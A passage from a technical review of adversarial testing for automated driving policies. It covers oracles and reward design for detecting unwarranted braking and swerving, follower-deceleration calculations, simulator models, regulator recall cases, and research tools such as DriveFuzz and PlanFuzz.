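A tester needs to combine surprise with a measure of danger, such as required deceleration. A car that unexpectedly accelerates away is harmless, and a slow car that has been visible for 200 m requires braking even though it is not surprising. The prediction model is also a weak point, because adversarial behaviour is rare in the recorded traffic that such models learn from. If the policy and the oracle share a prediction model, any mistake the policy makes because of that model will also be classified as warranted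 by the oracle.

### Test sets with few harmless encounters

An oracle for unwarranted braking is useful only if the test set contains encounters in which hard braking would be wrong. Pan and colleagues tested their braking monitor in 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking vehicle ahead. The test vehicle would have avoided a collision without braking in only 18 of them. The monitor commanded an emergency stop in four of those 18, a false-alarm rate of 22%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 48%, and Pan and colleagues call the 18 cases a "thin sample".

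In the same test, the monitor detected 99.95% of the avoidable collisions, and 99.99% of its braking commands were in encounters that would otherwise have ended in a collision. But 199,982 of the 200,000 encounters were dangerous, so a monitor that braked every time would have matched the second figure and detected every avoidable collision. High scores on such a test set are therefore no evidence that a system brakes only when it should.

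In the second test, pedestrian-sized targets crossed the vehicle's path, and 71,497 of the encounters were harmless. The monitor braked in 799 of these, or 1.1%, a far more precise estimate of unnecessary braking than the first test gave. It also missed 24% of the avoidable collisions, a weakness the first test did not reveal.

These false-alarm counts depend on a strict definition. Pan and colleagues count any braking command as false if the vehicle would have avoided contact without it, even if braking prevented a 10 cm near miss. A tester who also wants to prevent near misses should require a minimum gap in the run without braking before calling an encounter harmless.

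A search for collisions produces the same imbalance as the first test. To find overreactions, testers have to add mild encounters, such as cut-ins whose required deceleration always stays below 1 m/s².

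## What abrupt responses do to surrounding traffic

In the invented cut-in, braking at 7 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² leaves the test vehicle only 1.6 m more room behind the adversary. The harder braking creates a risk for the third car, 20 m behind, because its driver must also slow by 10.5 m/s and starts braking later. A swerve creates a similar risk for whoever is in the next lane. To find out whether escaping one conflict created another, a tester has to measure these road users too.

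### The car behind

The follower's required deceleration is the smallest constant braking, starting after the follower's reaction time, that avoids contact with the test vehicle. Suppose both vehicles start at the same speed, and the test vehicle loses Δv at a steady rate over T seconds and then holds its new speed. A follower that starts d metres behind and reacts after ρ seconds needs

b_follow = Δv² / 2R, where R = d − Δv · (ρ − T/2)

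R is the distance the follower has in which to lose the excess speed. The formula holds if the follower is still braking when the test vehicle stops braking.

With a reaction time of 1 s, the calculation for the third car runs as follows:

1. During the first second, the third car covers 25 m and the test vehicle 21.5 m, so the gap shrinks from 20 m to 16.5 m. The test vehicle is now travelling at 18 m/s.
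2. The test vehicle brakes for another 0.5 s, down to 14.5 m/s, and then holds that speed. While braking it travels 0.88 m further than it would have at 14.5 m/s, which gives R = 17.38 m.
3. The third car must lose 10.5 m/s within that room, so it needs 10.5² / (2 × 17.38) = 3.2 m/s².

If the third car starts 10 m behind, R is 7.38 m and the required deceleration rises to 7.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Reaction time matters as much as the starting gap.

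| Follower's reaction time | Required from 20 m behind | Required from 10 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 2.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| 1 s | 3.2 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 4.5 m/s² | 26 m/s² (impossible) |
| 2 s | 8.0 m/s² | Contact before braking starts |

Nearly all of the braking required of the third car results from braking by the policy that the cut-in did not require. If the policy had braked at 1 m/s² down to the adversary's 22 m/s, a follower with a 1 s reaction time would have needed to brake at only 0.2 m/s² from 20 m behind and 0.4 m/s² from 10 m, even though a driver 10 m behind at 25 m/s is tailgating, with a headway of 0.4 s.

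If the follower brakes at a deceleration b below the required value, it hits the test vehicle at a closing speed of √(Δv² − 2bR). A follower 10 m behind that starts braking at 5 m/s² after 1 s would hit the test vehicle at about 6 m/s. The closing speed at impact is worth recording alongside the required deceleration because it distinguishes a bump from a serious crash.

A follower that is already closing in must brake harder. If the third car is 20 m behind and travels at 28 m/s instead of 25 m/s, it must brake at 6.3 m/s², twice the deceleration needed at 25 m/s.

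The disturbance can also travel further back. Suppose the third car brakes only as hard as it must, and a fourth car follows it at the same distance with the same 1 s delay. With 20 m gaps, the fourth car must brake at 2.1 m/s², less than the third. With 10 m gaps, it must brake at 8.0 m/s², which is more than the third and about the limit for a car on a dry road. In dense traffic, the collision may therefore happen one or two cars behind the test vehicle, and a log that covers only the test vehicle's immediate neighbours would not record it.

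### The next lane

For a swerve, the corresponding measure is the smallest gap left between the test vehicle and the nearest road user in the next lane. Testers should measure this gap between the outlines of the two, sideways if they overlap lengthwise and along the lane if they don't.

Two 1.9 m wide cars centred in adjacent 3.5 m lanes are 1.6 m apart, so a 1 m swerve by one towards the other leaves 0.6 m. Steering fully past the adversary takes a sideways move of 1.9 m, so the test vehicle would hit a car alongside, even though the steer threat number for this manoeuvre was only 0.03. On a city street, a 0.7 m wide cyclist in the middle of a 1.5 m cycle lane starts 1.2 m from the test vehicle's side. A 1 m swerve leaves 0.2 m, which the cyclist's ordinary wobble could use up.

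If the next lane is empty alongside but a car is coming up from behind, that car becomes a follower when the test vehicle changes lanes, and the tester can calculate its required deceleration. For example, the car might be 30 m back and travelling at 25 m/s when the test vehicle enters its lane, with a driver who reacts after 1 s. If the test vehicle enters at 22 m/s, the car behind must brake at 0.2 m/s². If the policy has first braked to 14.5 m/s, the car behind must brake at 2.8 m/s². A policy that brakes hard and then swerves can therefore create a conflict in each lane.

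A large gap between the tested vehicle and a neighbouring vehicle does not always mean the response was safe, because the neighbour may have swerved to preserve the gap. The log should therefore include the neighbour's braking and steering, to be compared with a baseline run without the adversary.

### Followers in the simulator

Whether the third car hits the test vehicle depends mostly on how the simulator moves the third car. A replayed third car keeps its recorded speed of 25 m/s, so it hits the test vehicle 2.7 s after the cut-in, at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s. If the test vehicle instead braked gently to 22 m/s, the third car would still hit it 8.2 s after the cut-in. In replayed traffic, almost any lasting loss of speed ends in a rear-end collision if the run is long enough, so a tester cannot tell the violent response from the sensible one by counting collisions.

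Idealised car-following models have the opposite problem. The Intelligent Driver Model sets the follower's acceleration to

a = A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + v·τ + v·Δv / (2√(A·B))

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap, s₀ the gap at standstill, τ the preferred headway and Δv the closing speed. A is the maximum acceleration and B a comfortable deceleration. The formula contains no reaction time, so the follower responds the instant the test vehicle slows. The formula also sets no upper limit on braking. With A = 1 m/s², B = 1.5 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and τ = 1.5 s, a follower at 25 m/s that is 10 m behind a car travelling 10.5 m/s slower would brake at more than 200 m/s². Unless the simulator caps the follower's deceleration, the follower will avoid collisions that a real car could not.

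The same settings would also make the third car brake before the invented cut-in begins, when the test vehicle has not yet slowed. The 20 m gap is much shorter than the model's preferred gap at 25 m/s, so with a preferred speed of 30 m/s the third car would start braking at 3.4 m/s². To study close followers, a tester has to shorten the preferred headway or keep the third car at constant speed until the policy responds.

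A simulated following car is more useful if it has an explicit reaction time and braking limit, and the tester reruns the encounter over a range of both. The tester can then report, for example, that the third car collides only when its driver takes longer than 2 s to react, which is more informative than reporting only whether a collision occurred.

Testers can also leave the follower out of the simulation and use the test vehicle's logged motion to calculate the follower's required deceleration for any gap and reaction time. This takes little computation and avoids the choice of a traffic model. However, the policy cannot respond to a follower that is absent from the simulation, and some automated vehicles have braked because of someone coming up behind them.

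Leaving following vehicles out of a safety calculation changes what counts as safe. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives a deliberately simple example of a car on a one-lane road with stationary obstacles and no other traffic. The car brakes to a full stop, as hard as the road surface allows, whenever its estimated distance to an obstacle falls below a threshold. False detections might make it brake repeatedly, which the paper calls "functionally useless, but never unsafe". That is true without other traffic, but if another car is 10 m behind, every false detection could cause a crash, and a safety target that counts only obstacles hit would not include that crash.

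### Whether a rear-end collision counts against the policy

The nuPlan rules do not penalise the test vehicle when another vehicle runs into it from behind, but Scheel and colleagues include rear collisions in their overall score, which adds up collisions and departures from the road per 1,000 miles. They accept that rear collisions often result from other drivers' mistakes or from traffic that cannot react, but argue that some reveal serious misbehaviour, such as failing to start at a green light or "sudden, unsafe braking maneuvers". In their example, a policy stops abruptly after a short turn and the car behind crashes into it.

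Because they also count each type of collision separately, anyone can subtract the rear ones and see how much depends on them.

| Policy | All failures per 1,000 miles | Without rear collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues' method | 260 | 159 |
| Multi-step prediction | 341 | 216 |
| Cloning with disturbances | 567 | 156 |
| Cloning with disturbances, with the vehicle's past motion as input | 843 | 165 |

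The paper's method has less than half as many failures as cloning with disturbances when rear collisions are counted, but the two are level when they are excluded. Because the traffic was replayed, neither count gives the true difference. The cloned policy without past motion, which made the abrupt stop in the example, had only about a third as many comfort violations as the paper's method, so comfort scores evidently don't predict which policy will be hit from behind.

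Excusing every rear collision that follows an abrupt response seems wrong because it rewards a policy for braking at anything, but counting every one also seems wrong because it could teach the policy to brake too little for a pedestrian when a car is close behind. A better basis for the decision is to rerun the scenario with the policy's braking capped and the follower's reaction time and braking limit unchanged. With the third car 10 m behind, reacting after 1 s and braking at 5 m/s², there is no collision when the policy brakes at 1 m/s² to match the adversary's speed. The excess braking was therefore a cause of the crash, however much legal blame the tailgating driver bears.

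### Hard braking and crash rates

If hard braking tends to accompany crashes on real roads, that is some reason to measure it even in simulated runs that end without a collision. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, is the largest recent comparison of hard braking and crashes. The researchers matched ten years of public crash records from California and Virginia with hard-braking events from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software. The data cover about 166,000 road segments and 1.7 million crashes.

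*Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) sets the threshold for hard braking at a deceleration of 3 m/s² and treats each event as an evasive manoeuvre. Software calculates deceleration from wheel speed while the driver is navigating. Hard-braking events occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did.

The statistical model is a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. The expected number of crashes on a segment is its traffic exposure (volume times length times years) multiplied by

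λ = exp(β₀ + β₁ · log(hard-braking rate) + further terms)

where the further terms cover the type of road, the number of lanes and changes in it, ramps and curvature. Li and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.23 for Virginia and 0.02 for California, both positive beyond what chance would explain. Taking the logarithm as natural, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate would have about 17% more crashes per mile driven in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The California effect is very small, and a tenfold difference between two states is a warning against carrying either number over to somewhere else.

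One freeway segment shows how the correlation can arise. Vehicles joining and leaving cross paths within about 100 m at a merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hard braking is about 70 times as frequent there as on the average California freeway, and there has been a crash about every six weeks for a decade. The road layout probably causes both, and many of the hard stops may well have prevented a crash.

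The study compares places, so it does not estimate the risk of a single braking event. The braking data come from September 2025 while the crashes go back ten years, so the comparison can only pick up features that stay much the same over time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Arora and Li add that the results do not measure the risk of driving behaviour apart from location. A developer whose policy brakes hard twice as often as another on the same roads cannot conclude that it will have 17% more crashes. Estimating that would require following individual braking events, recording the gap and speed of the vehicle behind, and counting how many ended in contact.

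### Braking and swerving on public roads

US investigations provide slightly more direct evidence of how abrupt responses affect surrounding traffic, because they link individual braking events to crashes. The following cases involved ordinary traffic, and nobody was trying to provoke the vehicles.

NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022, after three reports of Cruise vehicles being hit from behind when they braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from the rear. NHTSA's summary closing the case, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), covers 7,632 hard-braking events. These were selected using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user.

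That is roughly one crash for every 760 events, but the ratio doesn't measure the risk of an unwarranted stop, because the 7,632 events include an unknown number of justified ones. If most were justified, the risk from the others could be far higher.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and lists three possible causes of unexpected braking. The software might mispredict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors might lose precision at such short range, or the software might react wrongly to something ahead that is unrelated to the follower. Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related, while NHTSA counted ten. Cruise also disputed the agency's conclusion, saying its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, and filed the recall to settle the matter. However, the vehicles could have a defect even if they rarely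 brake unexpectedly, if they do so mainly when someone is close behind.

The Zoox recall followed a similar pattern. According to Zoox, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas was accelerating on 24 April 2024, apparently to overtake a Zoox vehicle, when the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. The motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another motorcyclist approached quickly between lanes and crossed behind a Zoox vehicle from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision with the motorcycle and braked to avoid it, which contributed to the motorcycle hitting the vehicle.

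Zoox took interim containment measures the day after each crash and later changed the software. But it told the regulator that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was low. One of the four collisions in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) was not covered by the federal crash-reporting order, so a review of crash reports alone would have missed it.

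Both companies' cases suggest a gap in most adversarial tests, which put the adversary in front or to the side of the tested vehicle. A search for dangerous braking should also control a motorcycle approaching from behind at a higher speed, and include it in the policy's observations.

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. The agency's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) cites 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury, with a human operator in the driver's seat each time. Some of the cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them, while others hit stationary objects or failed to slow for traffic, so only part of the evidence concerns lateral movement.

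Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August for 223 vehicles, reports 21 incidents behind the investigation. It describes a defect that includes "abrupt steering adjustments in response to a developing traffic conflict" without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. The manoeuvre could begin with too little warning for the operator to correct it. It is unclear how many of the crashes involved a sudden swerve rather than an ordinary lane change done badly.

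Avride's fix restricts lateral manoeuvres and blocks lane changes when the software detects a potential conflict. This protects vehicles in the adjacent lane but may leave braking as the only way to avoid a collision. After such a change, a developer should rerun the same encounters with a car close behind and check whether the following car's required deceleration has increased.

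## Tests that search for the unwarranted response itself

A search for collisions gives the invented cut-in a poor score because the policy under test brakes at 7 m/s² and hits nothing. To find such runs deliberately, a tester has to give higher scores to runs in which the policy itself brakes, swerves or stops. Several research groups tried this, fully or partly, in 2021 and 2022. The faults they found are mainly of historical interest, because the driving software they tested is now old and much of it chose its manoeuvres by hand-written rules. Their search designs are still useful because newer methods, such as those of Guo and colleagues (2026) and Wang and colleagues (2026), search for collisions.

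A search can use measured braking as a signal to choose which encounter to try next, as an oracle to decide which runs to report as failures, or both. A tool that uses braking only as a signal can trigger hundreds of violent stops without reporting any of them.

### Braking as a search signal

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) applied it to complete driving systems with a tool called DriveFuzz, whose inputs are scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The team tested Autoware, an open-source system that several car makers have adopted, and Behavior Agent, a simpler system that comes with CARLA.

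DriveFuzz starts with an otherwise empty road, a starting point and a destination, and then makes the drive steadily harder:

1. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle.
2. Create several variants by changing the new element or the weather.
3. Run each variant, and report it if an oracle detects a failure.
4. If no variant fails, keep the one with the lowest driving-quality score and return to step 1.

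After a set number of cycles without a failure, the tool moves on to another route. The score that steers step 4 is

score = −(n_acc + n_brake + n_turn + n_over + n_under + c / d_min)

where each n is a number of simulation frames, d_min is the smallest distance to any other road user, and c is an adjustable weight. The table gives the conditions for counting a frame.

| Indicator | Condition | Unit |
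|---|---|---|
| Hard acceleration | Acceleration of at least 0.6 | g (0.6 g is 5.9 m/s²) |
| Hard braking | Deceleration of at least 0.6 | g |
| Hard turn | Steering-wheel angle of at least 20, and sideways speed divided by that angle of at least 0.18 | Degrees for the angle; none given for the speed |
| Oversteer or understeer | Estimated degree of at least 0.4 | None (scale from 0 to 1) |

According to Kim and colleagues, NHTSA has used thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 g for hard braking, and they chose the upper end. They set the two hard-turn thresholds by experiment. At a steering angle of 20 degrees, a ratio of 0.18 means a sideways speed of 3.6. If the unit is km/h, as it is for forward speed elsewhere in the paper, that is 1 m/s. If the unit is m/s, only a serious skid would qualify. With either unit, the hard-turn indicator would miss the 1 m motorway swerve from the earlier example.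 At 25 m/s, that swerve needs about 0.4 degrees at the front wheels, or roughly 6 degrees at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15 to 1, both below 20 degrees.

The invented cut-in would score very badly. Braking at 7 m/s² is 0.71 g, which counts as hard braking, so 1.5 s of it at 20 frames a second adds 30 hard-braking frames. With c set to 1 and the third car left out, the distance term adds only 0.07. A policy that braked gently at 1 m/s² would score about −0.1. Because DriveFuzz keeps variants that score badly, it would keep the one in which the policy overreacts, whereas the headway reward of Kuutti and colleagues favours the one in which the policy brakes gently.

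Emergencies raise the frame count even more. If the adversary cuts in and then brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², a test vehicle that responds correctly also brakes at about 8 m/s², for 3.1 s. That adds about 62 frames, twice as many as the needless stop. Counting frames also ignores how far the braking is from the threshold, so braking at 5.8 m/s² for ten seconds adds nothing.

DriveFuzz's oracles detect collisions, traffic violations (speeding, leaving the lane, running a red light) and standing still for more than 60 s without a legitimate reason, but not hard braking. With these oracles, Kim and colleagues found 34 bugs. Of these, 33 were new, with 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA itself. The developers had confirmed ten by the time of publication. The search took about a week. At an average of 150 s per run, four simulators running in parallel throughout would complete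 about 16,000 runs in that time.

A few of the bugs are unwarranted stops. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware's laser scanner registered the level road ahead as an obstacle, and the vehicle stopped and did not restart. Behavior Agent stopped indefinitely for a stationary vehicle on the pavement. The 60 s limit caught both failures, but it would have missed a hard stop followed by a quick restart.

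To test whether the score helped, Kim and colleagues ran the tool on Autoware in three six-hour runs with the score and three without it. The runs averaged 19 failures with the score and 10 without. All the failures in the runs with the score came from the same three bugs, in which Autoware detected an approaching vehicle and did nothing to avoid it. Although the score counts hard braking, it had led the search to more examples of too little reaction. The experiment switched the whole score on or off, so the distance term may account for most of the difference.

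To avoid absurd scenarios, Kim and colleagues suggest capping the speed of other vehicles at about 20 mph, or 9 m/s. The adversary in the invented cut-in travels at 22 m/s, so testing a motorway policy would mean raising that cap.

### Braking as a reported failure

scenoRITA, a tool by Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *scenoRITA*, uses hard braking as an oracle. It also checks for collisions, speeding, unsafe lane changes and fast acceleration, and each of the five has its own fitness function, a number that rises as a run gets closer to that violation. The definitions come from the driving grades used by the developers of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, which is also the system under test.

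The search is a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of successful candidates and alters them at random. Earlier tools of this kind combined two scenarios by swapping whole vehicles between them. Almanee and colleagues instead treat each road user as a candidate with ten properties, including its start, destination, speed, size and type, so one car can inherit its speed from one parent and its route from another. Vehicles may travel at 8 to 110 km/h, which covers the speeds of both cars in a motorway cut-in.

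The evaluation used 31,413 simulated tests on maps of three places in California. After software grouped similar violations and removed duplicates, scenoRITA's total was 1,026, compared with 831 for a search that swapped whole vehicles and 826 for random testing. The 24% gain over random testing is useful but modest. These totals cover all five types of violation, so they don't show how much better scenoRITA was at finding hard braking.

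Almanee and colleagues class hard braking as a comfort violation and connect it with motion sickness. This makes sense for passengers, because an emergency stop for a pedestrian is as unpleasant as a stop for nothing. But it doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted braking, so a developer looking for the latter still has to check the reported stops with one of the oracles from the earlier section on warranted responses. Much of the search may have gone into finding stops that pass.

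### Situations in which the plan should not change

A tester can avoid judging each stop by generating only situations in which no stop is needed. *Too Afraid to Drive* introduced this approach with the tool PlanFuzz. Its authors, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, were looking for security weaknesses, meaning ordinary-looking objects that could make an automated vehicle stop or give up a manoeuvre for no good reason. The property they test is

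safe to drive → no stop

and any run in which the left side holds and the vehicle stops anyway is a failure.

It is difficult to define "safe to drive" precisely enough for a computer. Wan and colleagues do so with planning invariants. Each has three parts: a driving situation, such as following a lane; conditions on everything nearby; and the decision that should not change while those conditions hold. For lane following, every stationary object must be outside the lane. Every pedestrian must be off the road and not heading towards it. Every other vehicle must be either following behind or in another lane with no sign of moving over. If so, the test vehicle should keep going. The conditions are cautious and come from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

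PlanFuzz places objects at random and then moves any that break one of the property's conditions to the nearest permitted position. A box that lands in the lane, for instance, ends up just outside it. Every test therefore meets those conditions, so the search never has to estimate how much braking was necessary.

The search still needs a measure of how close the planner came to stopping, which an output of only "continue" or "stop" does not provide. Wan and colleagues derive this measure from the planner's source code. They identify the comparisons that lead to a stop decision, such as whether the free width is less than the vehicle's width, and measure how far the values are from changing the result. The search then favours object positions that reduce this distance.

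PlanFuzz tested the rule-based planners in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, starting from 28,789 moments in 40 simulated drives. It found nine separate flaws, and a manual check found no false alarms. Eight of the flaws could keep the vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

One flaw arises on narrow roads. The planner adds a fixed safety margin to every roadside object, even one completely outside the lane. When there are objects on both sides, the margins can leave a gap narrower than the vehicle, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked and stops the vehicle. In a full simulation of the Autoware version, the vehicle was still stopped half an hour later. Another flaw made Apollo brake hard for a pedestrian who was already leaving the intersection.

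The starting moments that had revealed the nine flaws were also used to compare versions of the tool, with ten runs of up to 24 hours for each version.

| Version | Average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Full PlanFuzz | 46 s |
| Without the distance signal | 208 s |
| Without moving objects to permitted positions | 165 s |
| General-purpose fuzzer | None found in 24 hours |

A neural network has no such line of code, so the distance signal can't be used with a trained policy. It may not be needed, because trained policies usually output an acceleration or a path, which changes gradually, so the planned deceleration can serve as the signal instead. The invariants apply unchanged because they refer only to the scene and the decision.

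Their main limitation is that they cover only situations requiring no response. In the invented cut-in, the adversary enters the lane and the test vehicle must slow by 3 m/s, so no invariant for lane following applies. Testing mild cut-ins requires a rule that limits the response according to the severity of the conflict, such as "a slight conflict should lead to no more than slight braking".

### Rewarding contact or off-road driving

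*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) uses two driving policies, which it calls victims. Each is a network that receives an image from a front camera and chooses among nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. Both learned through reinforcement learning to drive straight across a T-junction in CARLA. An adversary with the same kind of network then trained for 101 episodes against one victim, whose network stayed fixed.

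Sharif and Marijan trained two such adversaries, one with a collision reward and one with an off-road reward. Both rewards include terms for progress and forward speed, plus 0.05 for each of two kinds of off-road driving, at the intersection and outside the lane. Only the collision reward adds 5.0 for contact with a vehicle or another object.

The paper describes the adversary itself learning to steer off the road as it crosses the junction, which suggests that the terms of the off-road reward measure the adversary's own driving rather than the victim's. Any effect on the victims would then be a by-product of what they saw through their cameras.

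The table shows average error rates over 50 test episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Victim | Measure | No adversary | Collision reward | Off-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collisions with cars | 0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Collisions with other objects | 0.02 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Off-road driving | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Time to first collision | – | 59.7 s | 13.8 s |
| 2 | Collisions with cars | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
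| 2 | Collisions with other objects | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Off-road driving | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Time to first collision | – | 28.0 s | 14.5 s |

The adversary with no reward for contact caused more failures of every kind in both victims. This may be partly because episodes with the collision-seeking adversary stopped early after a crash, which left less time for other errors. The collision-seeking adversary's training reward was also still fluctuating at the end of the 101 episodes, while the other's had settled. Each reward was used for only one adversary, so the result could as easily come from a tactic that one adversary happened to find as from a better reward.

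Retraining the victims against each adversary produced a clearer difference. Against the off-road adversary, collisions with cars fell from 0.55 to 0.08 for victim 1 and from 0.40 to 0.07 for victim 2. Against the collision-seeking adversary, they rose from 0.19 to 0.26 for victim 1 and from 0.10 to 0.39 for victim 2. Sharif and Marijan explain that the off-road adversary kept its distance, so the victims could learn to avoid trouble, while the deliberate crashes often left them no way to recover.

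This suggests that strange but non-aggressive behaviour can disturb a camera-based policy more than attempted ramming does. But neither reward included the victim's braking or steering, and the test recorded whether a victim left the road, not how sharply it turned. Victim 2 also often drove off the road without any adversary, so some of its errors were just poor driving.

### From a predicted lane change to an emergency stop

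Many driving systems predict where nearby vehicles will go and then plan around the predictions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for small changes to one car's motion that would make the predictions as wrong as possible. They tested three trained prediction models on 100 scenes from each of three collections of recorded traffic. By default, the altered path could differ from the recorded one by up to 1 m, and its speed, acceleration and jerk had to stay within limits taken from the same recordings.

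The search increased the average prediction error by 167%. In 62% of the attacks, the predicted path moved by more than half a lane width on average, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough to affect the vehicle's decisions. For Apolloscape, one of the three collections, the share was 54% when the altered path had to stay within 1 m of the original and 27% when the limit was 0.2 m. A version of the search that needed only the model's outputs worked about as well as one that used its gradients.

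In one scene, they followed the error through to the braking. A neighbouring car drives alongside the automated vehicle and stays in its own lane. The search altered its path by at most 0.5 m over 3 s, aiming to shift the prediction to the left, towards the automated vehicle:

1. The altered motion raises the average leftward error of the prediction from 0.18 to 1.27 m.
2. The predicted path now crosses the automated vehicle's own, as if the neighbour were changing lanes.
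3. The planner follows its rule for giving way, which is to stop before the crossing point.
4. The crossing point is so close that stopping before it would take a deceleration of 12 m/s².

The last step follows from the stopping formula, b = v² / 2d. The speed in this scene isn't given, but a car travelling at 12 m/s would have to brake at 12 m/s² to stop at a crossing point 6 m ahead. None of the braking was necessary in hindsight, because the neighbour never left its lane.

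No ordinary car could brake at 12 m/s². On a level road, tyres can slow a car by at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. Braking at 12 m/s² requires a coefficient of 1.22, but ordinary tyres on dry asphalt reach roughly 0.8 to 1.0, which allows 8 to 10 m/s². The planner therefore commanded more braking than the tyres could provide, and the car would have passed the stopping point even when braking at their limit. In the example, where the car is travelling at 12 m/s, it would need 9 m to stop at 8 m/s², not 6 m.

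Zhang and colleagues then retrained the prediction model on data with random disturbances added, and smoothed the paths it received. The leftward error fell to 0.91 m. The predicted path still crossed the vehicle's own, but the planner now called for braking of only 6 m/s², half the earlier figure. On a dry road, the actual reduction would be smaller, because the tyres limit braking to 8 to 10 m/s². A stop at 6 m/s² is still just above DriveFuzz's hard-braking threshold. Averaged over the models, the retraining reduced prediction error under attack by 26% but raised it by 11% in normal traffic.

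The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about braking. The search maximised prediction error, so the hard stop was a side effect in one selected case, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the attacks led to braking. They did reproduce a false lane change and a brake with Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, but don't say how hard it braked. The limits on the neighbouring car's motion were also loose. In the recordings used for the 12 m/s² case, it could accelerate at up to 9.9 m/s² along its path, compared with 2.6 and 1.5 m/s² in the other two collections. Many of the altered paths have unsteady acceleration, and a simple check for this caught 88% of the altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones.

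Even so, the case involves only road-user behaviour, because another driver could in principle produce the motion. Attacks on perception, such as the one in *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025), can also provoke sudden braking, but they do so by changing what the planner receives from its object detector.

### What the reward must contain

If a tester rewards the adversary only for the policy's peak deceleration, the adversary can earn the reward most easily by creating emergencies, because any competent policy brakes hard when a car stops suddenly in front of it. The search would then return many correct responses. The reward therefore needs a second term for how little braking the situation required, and how the two terms are combined matters.

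| Invented encounter | Policy's braking | Required braking | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-in used so far | 7 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² | 23 |
| The same cut-in, but the adversary then brakes at 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² | 1.2 |
| A merge 50 m ahead by a car 1 m/s slower | 0.5 m/s² | 0.01 m/s² | 0.49 m/s² | 50 |

Rewarding the policy's braking alone puts the emergency first. The ratio puts the distant merge first, although the policy barely touched the brakes, because dividing by a requirement close to zero makes any response look enormous. Only the difference puts the needless stop at the top. In the general objective for adversarial searches, the failure score then becomes

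F = b_provoked − b_req

where b_provoked is the peak of the provoked braking, measured with a paired run, and b_req is the required braking. Without the paired run, the search could earn its reward wherever the policy brakes hard anyway. Unlike a count of frames above a threshold, this score also rises steadily as the braking gets harder, so the search can tell a promising encounter from a hopeless one.

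A search will exploit any error in b_req. If the formula uses the adversary's speed and gap at the moment it enters the lane, the adversary's best tactic is to merge gently and brake hard a second later. If the formula covers only the adversary, the search can arrange for a pedestrian or another car to force the stop. Rerunning the encounter with the policy's braking capped, for example at 1 m/s², prevents most of these exploits. The adversary gets the reward only if the test vehicle still keeps an acceptable gap to everyone and obeys the traffic lights. Only runs with hard braking need this check, so it adds little computation. A policy that reacts far too late will fail the check, and the adversary will get no reward. This is reasonable because late braking is a different fault and needs its own search.

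Another option is to follow Wan and colleagues and restrict the adversary, so that hard braking is never necessary. For a car that merges and then holds its speed, keeping the required deceleration at or below 1 m/s² means merging at a gap of at least

d = (v_r − v_f)² / 2

in metres, with speeds in m/s. At 15 m ahead, the adversary could then be up to 5.5 m/s slower than the test vehicle. Inside these limits, the plain deceleration is a safe reward. A minimum gap is needed as well, since the formula would allow a car 3 m/s slower to merge only 4.5 m ahead, where many careful drivers would brake quite firmly. This method is simpler and cheaper than estimating b_req after every run, but it works only for manoeuvres whose demands the tester can calculate in advance.

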